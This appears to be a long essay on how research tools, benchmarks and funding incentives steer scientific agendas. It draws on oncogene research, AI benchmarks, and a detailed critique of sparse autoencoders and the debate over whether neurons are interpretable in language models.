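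Another researcher was interested in how a model keeps track of a variable, for instance when a user says that x stands for a certain word and then keeps using x. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models whose internals the researcher could examine struggled. The group wondered whether the mechanism was worth studying in a model that could barely do the task.

Bucknall and Trager conclude that access to models considerably influences which research agendas people choose, and that researchers drop some agendas for lack of it. Their twelve interviews cannot show how often this happens, and open models have improved much since 2023. Access also matters only where it is the main obstacle. One interviewee said that no interpretability technique was yet mature enough to use on the largest models, so better access would not have helped that work much at the time.

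Small design choices in an API can also steer research. Most customers have little use for the probability of each possible next word, but Bucknall and Trager found that access to it was particularly important for research on robustness. A company that adds or removes this feature makes that research easier or harder, probably without thinking of it as a decision about research. Bucknall and Trager want companies to support the work that current access neglects by building special APIs for researchers, with more information about each model and more ways to train it.

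### A theory and its techniques in one package

Some tools are useful only to people who accept a certain theory, so infrastructure does more to steer research than make some studies easier. The sociologist Joan Fujimura described such a case in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), for which she interviewed scientists, students, administrators and company managers and observed work in laboratories.

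Until the mid-1970s, American cancer researchers approached the disease in many ways, studying hormones, the immune system, chemicals, radiation, viruses or inherited tendencies in mice. Then a group of molecular biologists and virologists proposed that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. They could test this theory with recombinant DNA techniques, new ways of cutting, joining, copying and reading DNA.

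These techniques were difficult at first, and separating pieces of DNA by size with a centrifuge, for example, took "golden hands". By the early 1980s a laboratory could buy machines for many of the steps, order enzymes by post, and follow recipes from a published manual. Standard techniques spread easily because people no longer had to learn them from the inventors.

Oncogene researchers also gave away their probes, pieces of DNA that help locate a matching gene by binding to it. One laboratory received so many requests that a technician worked full-time making and mailing probes. The laboratory eventually passed its stocks to a national collection, which charged only for maintenance and shipping.

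Laboratories could get the probes almost regardless of which theory of cancer they favored. But the makers had designed the probes around hypotheses about which genes cause cancer, so a laboratory that ordered one received a gene to look for and a way to interpret the result. An immunologist who thought the theory was mistaken could order the same probe but would have had little use for it. Petri's default "concerning" score is similar.

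The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may come from relabelling, since the category was new in 1983. But the agency's spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, an older category, also rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

Skills helped keep the movement going. A graduate student told Fujimura about switching from immunology to studying an oncogene after a professor pointed out that there was money for it. The student reasoned that "you can always change later". A postdoctoral researcher was sure training in an oncogene laboratory would lead to a job in a university or industry. Fujimura judged that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had, and the grants, jobs, courses and suppliers were all in place.

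Switching agendas later may be harder than the student thought. Suppose two agendas are equally attractive, except that a researcher already knows the tools for one and would need 1 unit of effort to learn the tools for the other. In the choice model above, the researcher stays with the familiar agenda about 73% of the time. A tool that sways a researcher's first choice therefore affects later choices too, even if the other agenda has equally good tools by then.

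The director of the National Cancer Institute said in 1983 that other research would have to make way for oncogenes, because the budget was unlikely to grow. He noted that the institute had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years, so some older work was displaced outright and did not just get a smaller share of funding. But he said the institute made the cuts on scientific grounds, and if he was right, they were not steering.

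Oncogene research also had scientific attractions. Almost everyone Fujimura spoke to was excited by the new molecular biology, and one biochemist said it raised questions "which there is as yet no other way of approaching". J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's main advocates, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for discovering the origin of the cancer-causing genes that some viruses carry. Fujimura cautions that scientists exploring any new territory will probably find something interesting. The early discoveries showed that oncogenes were worth studying, but not that they deserved so much more money than the alternatives.

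The case also suggests that tools don't simply shape research from outside. Advocates of the theory deliberately proposed problems that laboratories could tackle with equipment and skills they had or could easily acquire. The publisher's description of Fujimura's later book, *Crafting Science*, presents theories, technologies and practices as "co-constructed". Scientists adapted the tools and the theory to each other, so it makes little sense to ask which one alone caused the bandwagon.

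### Metrics and easily judged results

Once many researchers use the same test, a high score can become the goal. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) extended Hooker's idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. They used the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, an eight-task language benchmark, to work out how the ranking would change with fewer tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks put six different models in first place and produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

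All 55 were strong models, so some of these changes may reflect small differences in score. Task format is a more serious problem because it can favour a whole type of model. In GLUE, an earlier benchmark, seven of the eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are well suited to this because they can compare words across texts directly. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged other designs.

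Researchers can't easily ignore a popular benchmark, because reviewers ask for it. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models and had more than 500 citations, and found that every one reported results on GLUE.

A new method can replace an established one even when the field's metric is biased against it. Translation researchers long relied on BLEU, an automatic score that counts how many short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Critics noted early on that BLEU might favour systems that translate phrase by phrase. As Saphra and colleagues recount, neural systems still won the field's annual competitions within about two years of a series of advances in the mid-2010s, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. If BLEU slowed the adoption of neural translation, it did not do so for long once the hardware was good enough.

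Benchmarks can also expose weak ideas. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said measurement had helped their field give up elegant methods that did not work well. This is a strong defense of benchmarks when they measure something close to what people want, as translation scores roughly do. It is weaker in AI safety, where nobody can directly measure how much an agenda reduces the risk of catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, and they may not find out for years that a substitute was poor.

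Reviewers and funders have the same difficulty, which gives them a reason to prefer results they can assess quickly. Many of the language researchers said a better benchmark score was the only kind of result that needed no further justification. Older interviewees remembered when DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work without asking for specific results. One said a new director changed this in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Some blamed the emphasis on evaluations for a lack of funding for ideas that did not do well immediately, including neural networks before 2011. If they are right, hardware only partly explains the long delay that Hooker describes.

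Cancer researchers were under similar pressure. A virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject anyone who admitted that progress might take more than five years. A senior scientist explained that a new professor needs preliminary data to win a first grant but has little money to collect it, and so adds a small piece to a popular topic. The tools helped determine which topics could meet these demands, though neither scientist blamed the tools for the pressure itself.

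AI safety researchers face some of the same incentives. A funder can understand a table of misbehaviour scores for 14 models in a few minutes, but may need an expert's help to judge a new definition of agency. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such differences also affect who stays in the field, because people who choose easy problems have more to show for their time. Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that company leaders and governments probably won't allow the release of an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved, but may overlook one they don't understand. Solving only the problems that are easy to understand could then bring forward the release of systems that are still dangerous.

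Even so, preferring results that people can check is often sensible. Mistakes are easier to find in a repeatable experiment than in a long argument about future AI systems, and a funder who cannot tell good conceptual work from bad might waste a lot of money on it. The preference steers research when funders pass over work they would have supported if they had been able to judge it.

### Telling steering from merit

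The number of people working on an agenda can't show whether tools or good ideas attracted them. In the choice model, an agenda's share depends on its value minus the effort it requires. A tool that lowers the effort by 1 unit has the same effect on the share as a discovery that raises the value by 1 unit. Separating the two explanations requires a case where only the effort or only the value changed.

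GPUs provide a fairly good test of whether tools steer research, because companies developed them for graphics and not because neural networks looked promising. The surge of research that followed suggests that cost had been holding the field back. But GPUs also made it possible to train much better networks, so the surge may partly reflect the greater value of the work. A cleaner test would compare two agendas that seemed equally promising, where only one received a tool, for reasons unrelated to its merits. Economists have studied such cases in other sciences.

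Timing can also help show whether a tool steered research. If many researchers were already moving into an agenda before the tool appeared, its builders were probably responding to demand. If interest rose only afterwards, the tool may have caused it, though it might simply have let people do what they already wanted to do. For example, some of the academics who told Bucknall and Trager about projects they had given up would have changed topic with better access, but towards the questions they thought most important. A funder could check for this by asking researchers to rank topics as if good tools existed for all of them, then comparing the rankings with what they chose once a real tool came out.

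Another test is to compare methods on a task that none of their supporters designed. One team could hide a flaw in a model, and other teams could search for it using different methods, with equal time and computing power. If the popular method usually won, its popularity would probably be deserved. If a simpler method with fewer users did just as well, convenience or habit would more likely explain the popular method's lead in users. One contest would not be enough, since Dehghani and colleagues showed how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks.

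Observing what researchers do when a neglected agenda gets good tools would also help. Experienced researchers may stay with their current agenda to keep using their skills, even if they no longer think it is the best one. New students have fewer skills to lose, so their choices are better evidence of how promising each agenda looks, although many will follow their supervisors.

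## The assumptions built into sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are AI safety's nearest equivalent to the DNA probes that oncogene researchers gave away. Anyone can download an SAE, but it is built on hypotheses about what there is to find, which may be right. SAEs are a good test of the critics' argument because their main assumptions can be written as a short formula, and researchers have tested those assumptions publicly for several years.

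### How the method works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer uses this list to calculate new values, which it adds to the list's numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are one kind of activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. The numbers encode information the model has computed from the text so far, but people can rarely interpret any one of them.

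An SAE is a small separate network. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer and, with luck, more readable list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of adjustable weights, b_enc is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call the entries of z latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

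Each latent has its own column in W_dec. That column is a direction in activation space, and the full set of these directions is called the dictionary. The rebuilt activations are therefore a sum of the directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many millions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

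The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which is zero when the rebuilt activations match the originals exactly. Σ_j z_j, the sum of the latents, is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. It pushes most latents to zero, so the SAE has to describe each token with a few of them. Training usually also limits the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the latents smaller, without changing the reconstruction.

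For one set of experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of activations, with between 80 and 320 active at once. To find out what a latent represents, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Researchers have found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

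### What the method takes for granted

An SAE's decoder just adds up directions, so the SAE can work as intended only if the model represents its concepts, or features, as directions. The sparsity penalty makes sense only if few features are active at once. That is plausible for language, since most passages have nothing to do with any given topic, such as bridges or Hebrew.

Training an SAE also assumes that a model's neurons are the wrong unit to study. Each layer already has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to that number. The neurons therefore already form a dictionary, and nobody would need to train another if each neuron had a clear meaning. Many researchers decided that neurons were the wrong unit because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by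 letting the features overlap.

Superposition is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles than exactly so. A space of 2,304 dimensions fits only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to each other, but two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If a model reads off a feature with strength 1 while 20 others are active, the small overlaps add an error of about √20 × 0.02, or 0.09, which is tolerable. With 2,000 others active, the error would be about 0.9, almost as large as the signal. Superposition therefore lets a network represent extra features only if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

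*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and one feature raises both neurons while the other raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer does not represent more features than it has neurons.

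### Feature absorption

Even if all these assumptions hold, the loss can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a model represents the features "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions of length 1. When it reads the word "snake", both features are active with strength 1.

An SAE with a separate latent for each feature rebuilds this perfectly. Both latents have the value 1, so the penalty, which is their sum, is 2. Suppose a merged latent that points halfway between the two features replaces the "snake" latent. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, so the merged latent alone can rebuild the activations with a value of about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is about 30% lower, so training favours the merged latent.

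The SAE still uses the "starts with S" latent for other words that start with S. The encoder can switch it off for "snake" by subtracting the strength of the "snake" feature from the strength of the "starts with S" feature, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". This arrangement, which researchers call feature absorption, lets the SAE use one fewer latent for "snake" without making the reconstruction worse, because the word always starts with S and the SAE never needs the "snake" direction alone.

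Replacing the sum with a count of active latents would not help, because the merged version uses one latent where the accurate version uses two. The problem is the assumption, built into the loss, that the shortest description is the true one, which is wrong whenever one feature implies another.

A researcher who finds a latent that fires on "sun", "seven" and "silver" will naturally label it "starts with S" and may not notice that it doesn't fire on another S word that has its own latent. The same gap would matter much more if a deception latent didn't fire on a common kind of lie because that kind had its own latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against taking an inactive latent as evidence that the model lacks the information. Some newer designs nest small dictionaries inside larger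 ones or link general latents to specific ones. These designs may suit hierarchical concepts, but they add new assumptions about how a model organises its concepts.

### How the encoder presumes a shape for concepts

Researchers often choose between SAE encoders by how well they balance reconstruction and sparsity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the choice also affects which concepts an SAE can find. It describes an encoder as a linear calculation followed by a projection, which moves the resulting list of numbers to the nearest list that the encoder allows. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers. TopK allows only lists with at most k numbers above zero, so it keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

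A sparse autoencoder's activation function determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. For a latent to represent exactly one concept, its region has to match the shape of that concept. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, the region's boundary is always flat.

| Encoder | Presumed shape of concepts | Handles concepts that no flat boundary separates? | Handles concepts with different numbers of dimensions? |
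|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | No | Yes |
| TopK | Concepts lie at different angles and have equally many dimensions | Partly | No |

A flat boundary can fail to separate concepts that differ only in magnitude. Suppose a model represents one concept with the value 1 along some direction, another with the value 3 along the same direction, and all other text with 0. A ReLU latent could pick out the second concept by firing above 2, but it could not pick out the first, because firing above 0.5 would also include the second concept and firing below 2 would also include all other text. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real models sometimes distinguish concepts by magnitude.

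TopK has trouble with concepts that need different numbers of directions, because it keeps the same number of latents active for every token, whether the token needs few or many. Truth may need only one direction, while the days of the week lie around a circle and need two. Refusing a request seems to involve several.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on toy data, partly artificial data and real model activations. SAEs missed the concepts whose shape they did not allow for. A new design called SpaDE, which allows for both problems, found some concepts that the others missed. They conclude that no single SAE is best for every model, and that researchers should choose one to match how the model organises its concepts. But nobody fully knows this, and SAEs are one of the tools researchers use to find out.

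Dictionary methods, including SpaDE, can also differ more fundamentally in what it means to recover a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form a curve or surface. An SAE can represent such a shape with a group of directions whose span contains it, while other methods place landmark points along it.

Researchers who train an SAE have to choose an encoder and may think about these issues then, but those who download one inherit the choice. For example, the SAEs in Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope collection, for Gemma 2, use JumpReLU. If a researcher searches them for a concept and finds nothing, the result may reflect the choice of JumpReLU more than it reflects Gemma 2 itself.

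### Checks against known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with the dictionary, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to produce each example. Unlike real features, these were uncorrelated, but the data otherwise matched what SAEs assume. The SAEs also had the correct number of latents and sparsity.

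In the more realistic of two versions, some features were up to about 20,000 times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

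TopK's success may not carry over to real models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per example and 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows the correct number of latents to keep for a real model, and it probably varies from token to token.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. In a dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 directions closest to any activation vector have an average cosine with it of only about 0.28, so none is a good match. But they all point slightly toward the vector, and their errors partly cancel when they are added together. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.8 with the vector, enough to explain about 63% of its variance. A dictionary that had learned nothing could therefore come fairly close to the reconstruction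 quality of the SAEs in the experiment.

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values. They also tested a "soft-frozen" version, which could adjust its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

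They used four standard tests. The reconstruction test measures explained variance. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. Sparse probing checks whether a single latent can identify a property such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing transfers values between tokens, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

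The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

These comparisons make SAEs look somewhat worse than they are, because the soft-frozen version, which did best on reconstruction and editing, is not very random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The version with a completely random decoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 for causal editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. So training does improve results on most of these tests. Sparse probing is the exception, since some of the tens of thousands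 of latents will match a concept by luck. In one setting, a completely random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. That is a fair reading, but it leaves users with a problem, because an SAE may score well on the usual tests even if its assumptions are wrong for a given model.

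### Autoencoders on untrained networks

The previous experiment randomised the SAE, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had never been trained, and in others they had replaced the learned weights with random numbers of similar size. None of these networks could predict text, so an SAE should find no sophisticated concepts in them.

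Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the trained and random networks and had a language model describe 100 sampled latents from each. In many settings the descriptions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, and the resulting descriptions were little more accurate than chance.

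They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, and that a random network largely preserves it. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces a distinctive pattern of activations even in a network that has learned nothing. An SAE can find this pattern, and a language model can correctly describe it as that word.

The latents in random networks tended to respond to only one token or a handful at every depth, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. SAEs therefore do pick up something that models learn, although the usual interpretability score largely fails to measure it.

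Other interpretability methods have the same weakness. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) say that probes and even causal experiments can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because their standard analysis did not correct for testing so many points in the brain. A researcher who switches from SAEs to another method still needs a control like Heap's.

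### The claim that neurons were clean all along

Most of this work assumes that neurons are the wrong unit and evaluates how well SAEs improve on them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field should never have given up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay "a working hypothesis". He helped produce some of the evidence he now thinks people misread.

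The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually studied such neurons by having an algorithm generate the image that activated them most. According to Leiphone's summary of the argument, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, this method added whiskers and fur because the training images included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata used settings that kept the generated images closer to real ones, and also looked at what made the neuron strongly negative. He concluded that it detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces and jets of flame, and responds negatively to round ones.

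In another example, a group of neurons appeared to detect dogs but also received a signal about cars. Cammarata and Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, found the group in 2019 and thought the network was storing its car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. According to Leiphone, he thinks the neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as cars and dogs often do. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

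He attributes much of the remaining confusion to InceptionV1's design. When he and his colleagues first studied the neurons in its last layer, almost none made sense. In a model with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the model. If networks deal with a shortage of neurons by superposition, unrelated features should have ended up sharing neurons. Instead, he found that each neuron covered a broader but coherent category. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

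His alternative explanation for neurons with several functions is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

This explanation needs strict tests, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two things. Leiphone illustrates it with a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli, but a similar path might be found through a random list. Cammarata's best answer is that he has watched neurons develop during training. The order in which a neuron's uses appear can contradict a proposed path, though a blind comparison with randomly chosen pairs would be more convincing.

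Estimates of neuron interpretability in language models have risen sharply. Cammarata cites Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

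Better tools probably explain some of this difference, but the models and definitions also changed and may explain some of it too. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive for legal terms and negative for recipes. The new method counts this as two poles with one function each, while a count of whole neurons would treat it as one neuron with two unrelated functions. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included. A better comparison would apply the 2023 and 2026 methods to the same neurons.

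Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also has an interest in the outcome. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes tests by outsiders more valuable, though it is no reason to think the essay is wrong.

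### The companion paper and the replies

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues gave more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. By tracing what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, they found that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

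They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "about American states" would usually exclude it. Heap's random networks had good descriptions too, so this test is weak evidence that a neuron does what its description says. In a more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that could be repaired.

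Researchers at other organisations partly agree with Goodfire, including some at Anthropic, which had done much to popularise SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the Bible, but it adds "John" both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the biblical text is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Part 2* uses neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

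The most detailed criticism concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

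| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire also left one always-active part of its model alone. It reported that the rest of the model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but inneratom-ai found that the figure is about 18% when that part is included.

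These figures show how much work it would take to fully explain even one token, but not whether individual neurons have clear meanings. Every neuron could have a clear meaning and there could still be too many for a person to follow, though AI agents might be able to. As of late November, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that matters more for safety. Researchers want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on ordinary text may be of limited use. The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. SAEs ought to face the same tests.

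Results on whole computations are more modest than those on single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in at least one layer was both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour. Examples include grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. The test is strict, so neurons can still be meaningful on prompts where it fails, but the failures suggest that much of what the model does involves larger groups or several layers.

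Both sides may also be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer shares the residual stream, so there is much more reason to compress information there, but compressing it everywhere would cause too much interference. Many SAEs, including those that Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues tested, work on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and people could still need something like an SAE to read the residual stream.

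### Seeing, testing and leaving an assumption

Every research tool has assumptions built into it, including Cammarata's new methods for studying neurons. An assumption becomes a fault when the tool's users cannot see it, test it or work without it.

SAE users can find most of these assumptions. The sparsity penalty is in the training objective, and Hindupur and colleagues have set out the assumptions built into each encoder. But someone browsing a downloaded collection of features sees labels such as "starts with S" rather than the training objective, and can easily take the labels as a list of what the model contains.

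Testing these assumptions has been harder, because for several years researchers relied on scores that could be nearly as high for partly random SAEs, or for SAEs trained on untrained networks, as for ordinary ones. Researchers now have controls for this, and Korznikov and colleagues offer theirs for anyone to reuse. Tests on artificial data can also show which assumption has failed. On real models, researchers can check for absorption in simple cases such as spelling, where they know the right answer, but they can't yet do this for something like deception.

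Switching to another SAE or to neurons takes little compute. Each SAE in Korznikov's experiments took about 12 hours to train on a single processor, so a user who distrusts JumpReLU can try another encoder. Researchers are still inventing new ones. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026), for instance, transforms the activations before looking for features. Using neurons takes even less compute because they are already part of the model, and general tools such as NNsight can read them as easily as they can run an SAE.

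The assumption that neurons are the wrong unit is the hardest to test using SAEs themselves. An SAE produces a dictionary whether or not the network uses superposition, and the dictionary may look convincing either way. Researchers could discover that neurons were clearer than expected only by continuing to study them after most of the field had a reason to stop. Some did, including Transluce, which showed in November 2025 that neurons alone can give compact and accurate accounts of how a model produces an output. How much the assumption harmed the field therefore depends on how many others would have kept studying neurons if ready-made SAEs had not been so easy to use.

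## Whether tooling caused the rise of sparse autoencoders in interpretability

After autumn 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) quickly became one of the most popular topics in interpretability. Ready-made SAEs and software may have drawn researchers in, or researchers may have come for the ideas, or because respected laboratories and mentors were already working on SAEs. One can tell these explanations apart by looking at timing, or at whether SAE research concentrated on models for which SAEs had been released. The causes can also work together, and some may have mattered more at the start than later.

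### Which came first

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that SAEs could find readable features in language models. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) credits these two papers with setting off much of the later work.

Most of the shared tools came afterwards. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old language model that needs little computing power. Bloom also created SAELens, a software library for training and analysing SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, later hosted SAE latents with automatically written labels and example passages. Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope collection of SAEs in the summer of 2024, and SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, followed in December.

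Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE designs with their publication dates. Anthropic published the first, six more appeared between 26 April and 31 July 2024, and the last appeared in December 2024. So seven of the eight existed by about the time Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Five of the eight came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which could train their own SAEs.

Released SAEs therefore did not start the boom among the people who designed SAEs, and ideas explain it better. Cammarata, who now thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition, says researchers turned to methods like SAEs because networks seemed too tangled to study directly. The dates are much weaker evidence about students and small university groups, who mostly wanted to use SAEs and could not easily have trained large ones.

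The effect of mentoring is hard to separate from that of tooling because the same people often provided both. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, leads the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, and helped develop several of the eight designs. Kantamneni's study came out of MATS, a mentoring programme in which Nanda supervised a group. A student there who chose SAEs may have been following Nanda's interests, using convenient tools, or making an independent judgment, and the publication record would be the same in each case.

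A monthly count of SAE papers, listing the models each one studied, would help show whether tooling caused the rise. The dates of eight designs are a poor substitute because they leave out everyone who used SAEs without redesigning them. The most informative comparison would be between two similar open models, only one of which had SAEs available for download. If SAE papers on that model increased after the release while those on the other held steady, the tools probably brought in new SAE work. If those on the other fell by the same amount, the tools only changed which model people studied.

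### Progress measured by reconstruction

For more than a year, researchers mainly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations while keeping few latents active. Training already measures both, so these scores take almost no extra work to collect. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the scores are easy to improve, but that improving them does not necessarily mean anyone understands the model better.

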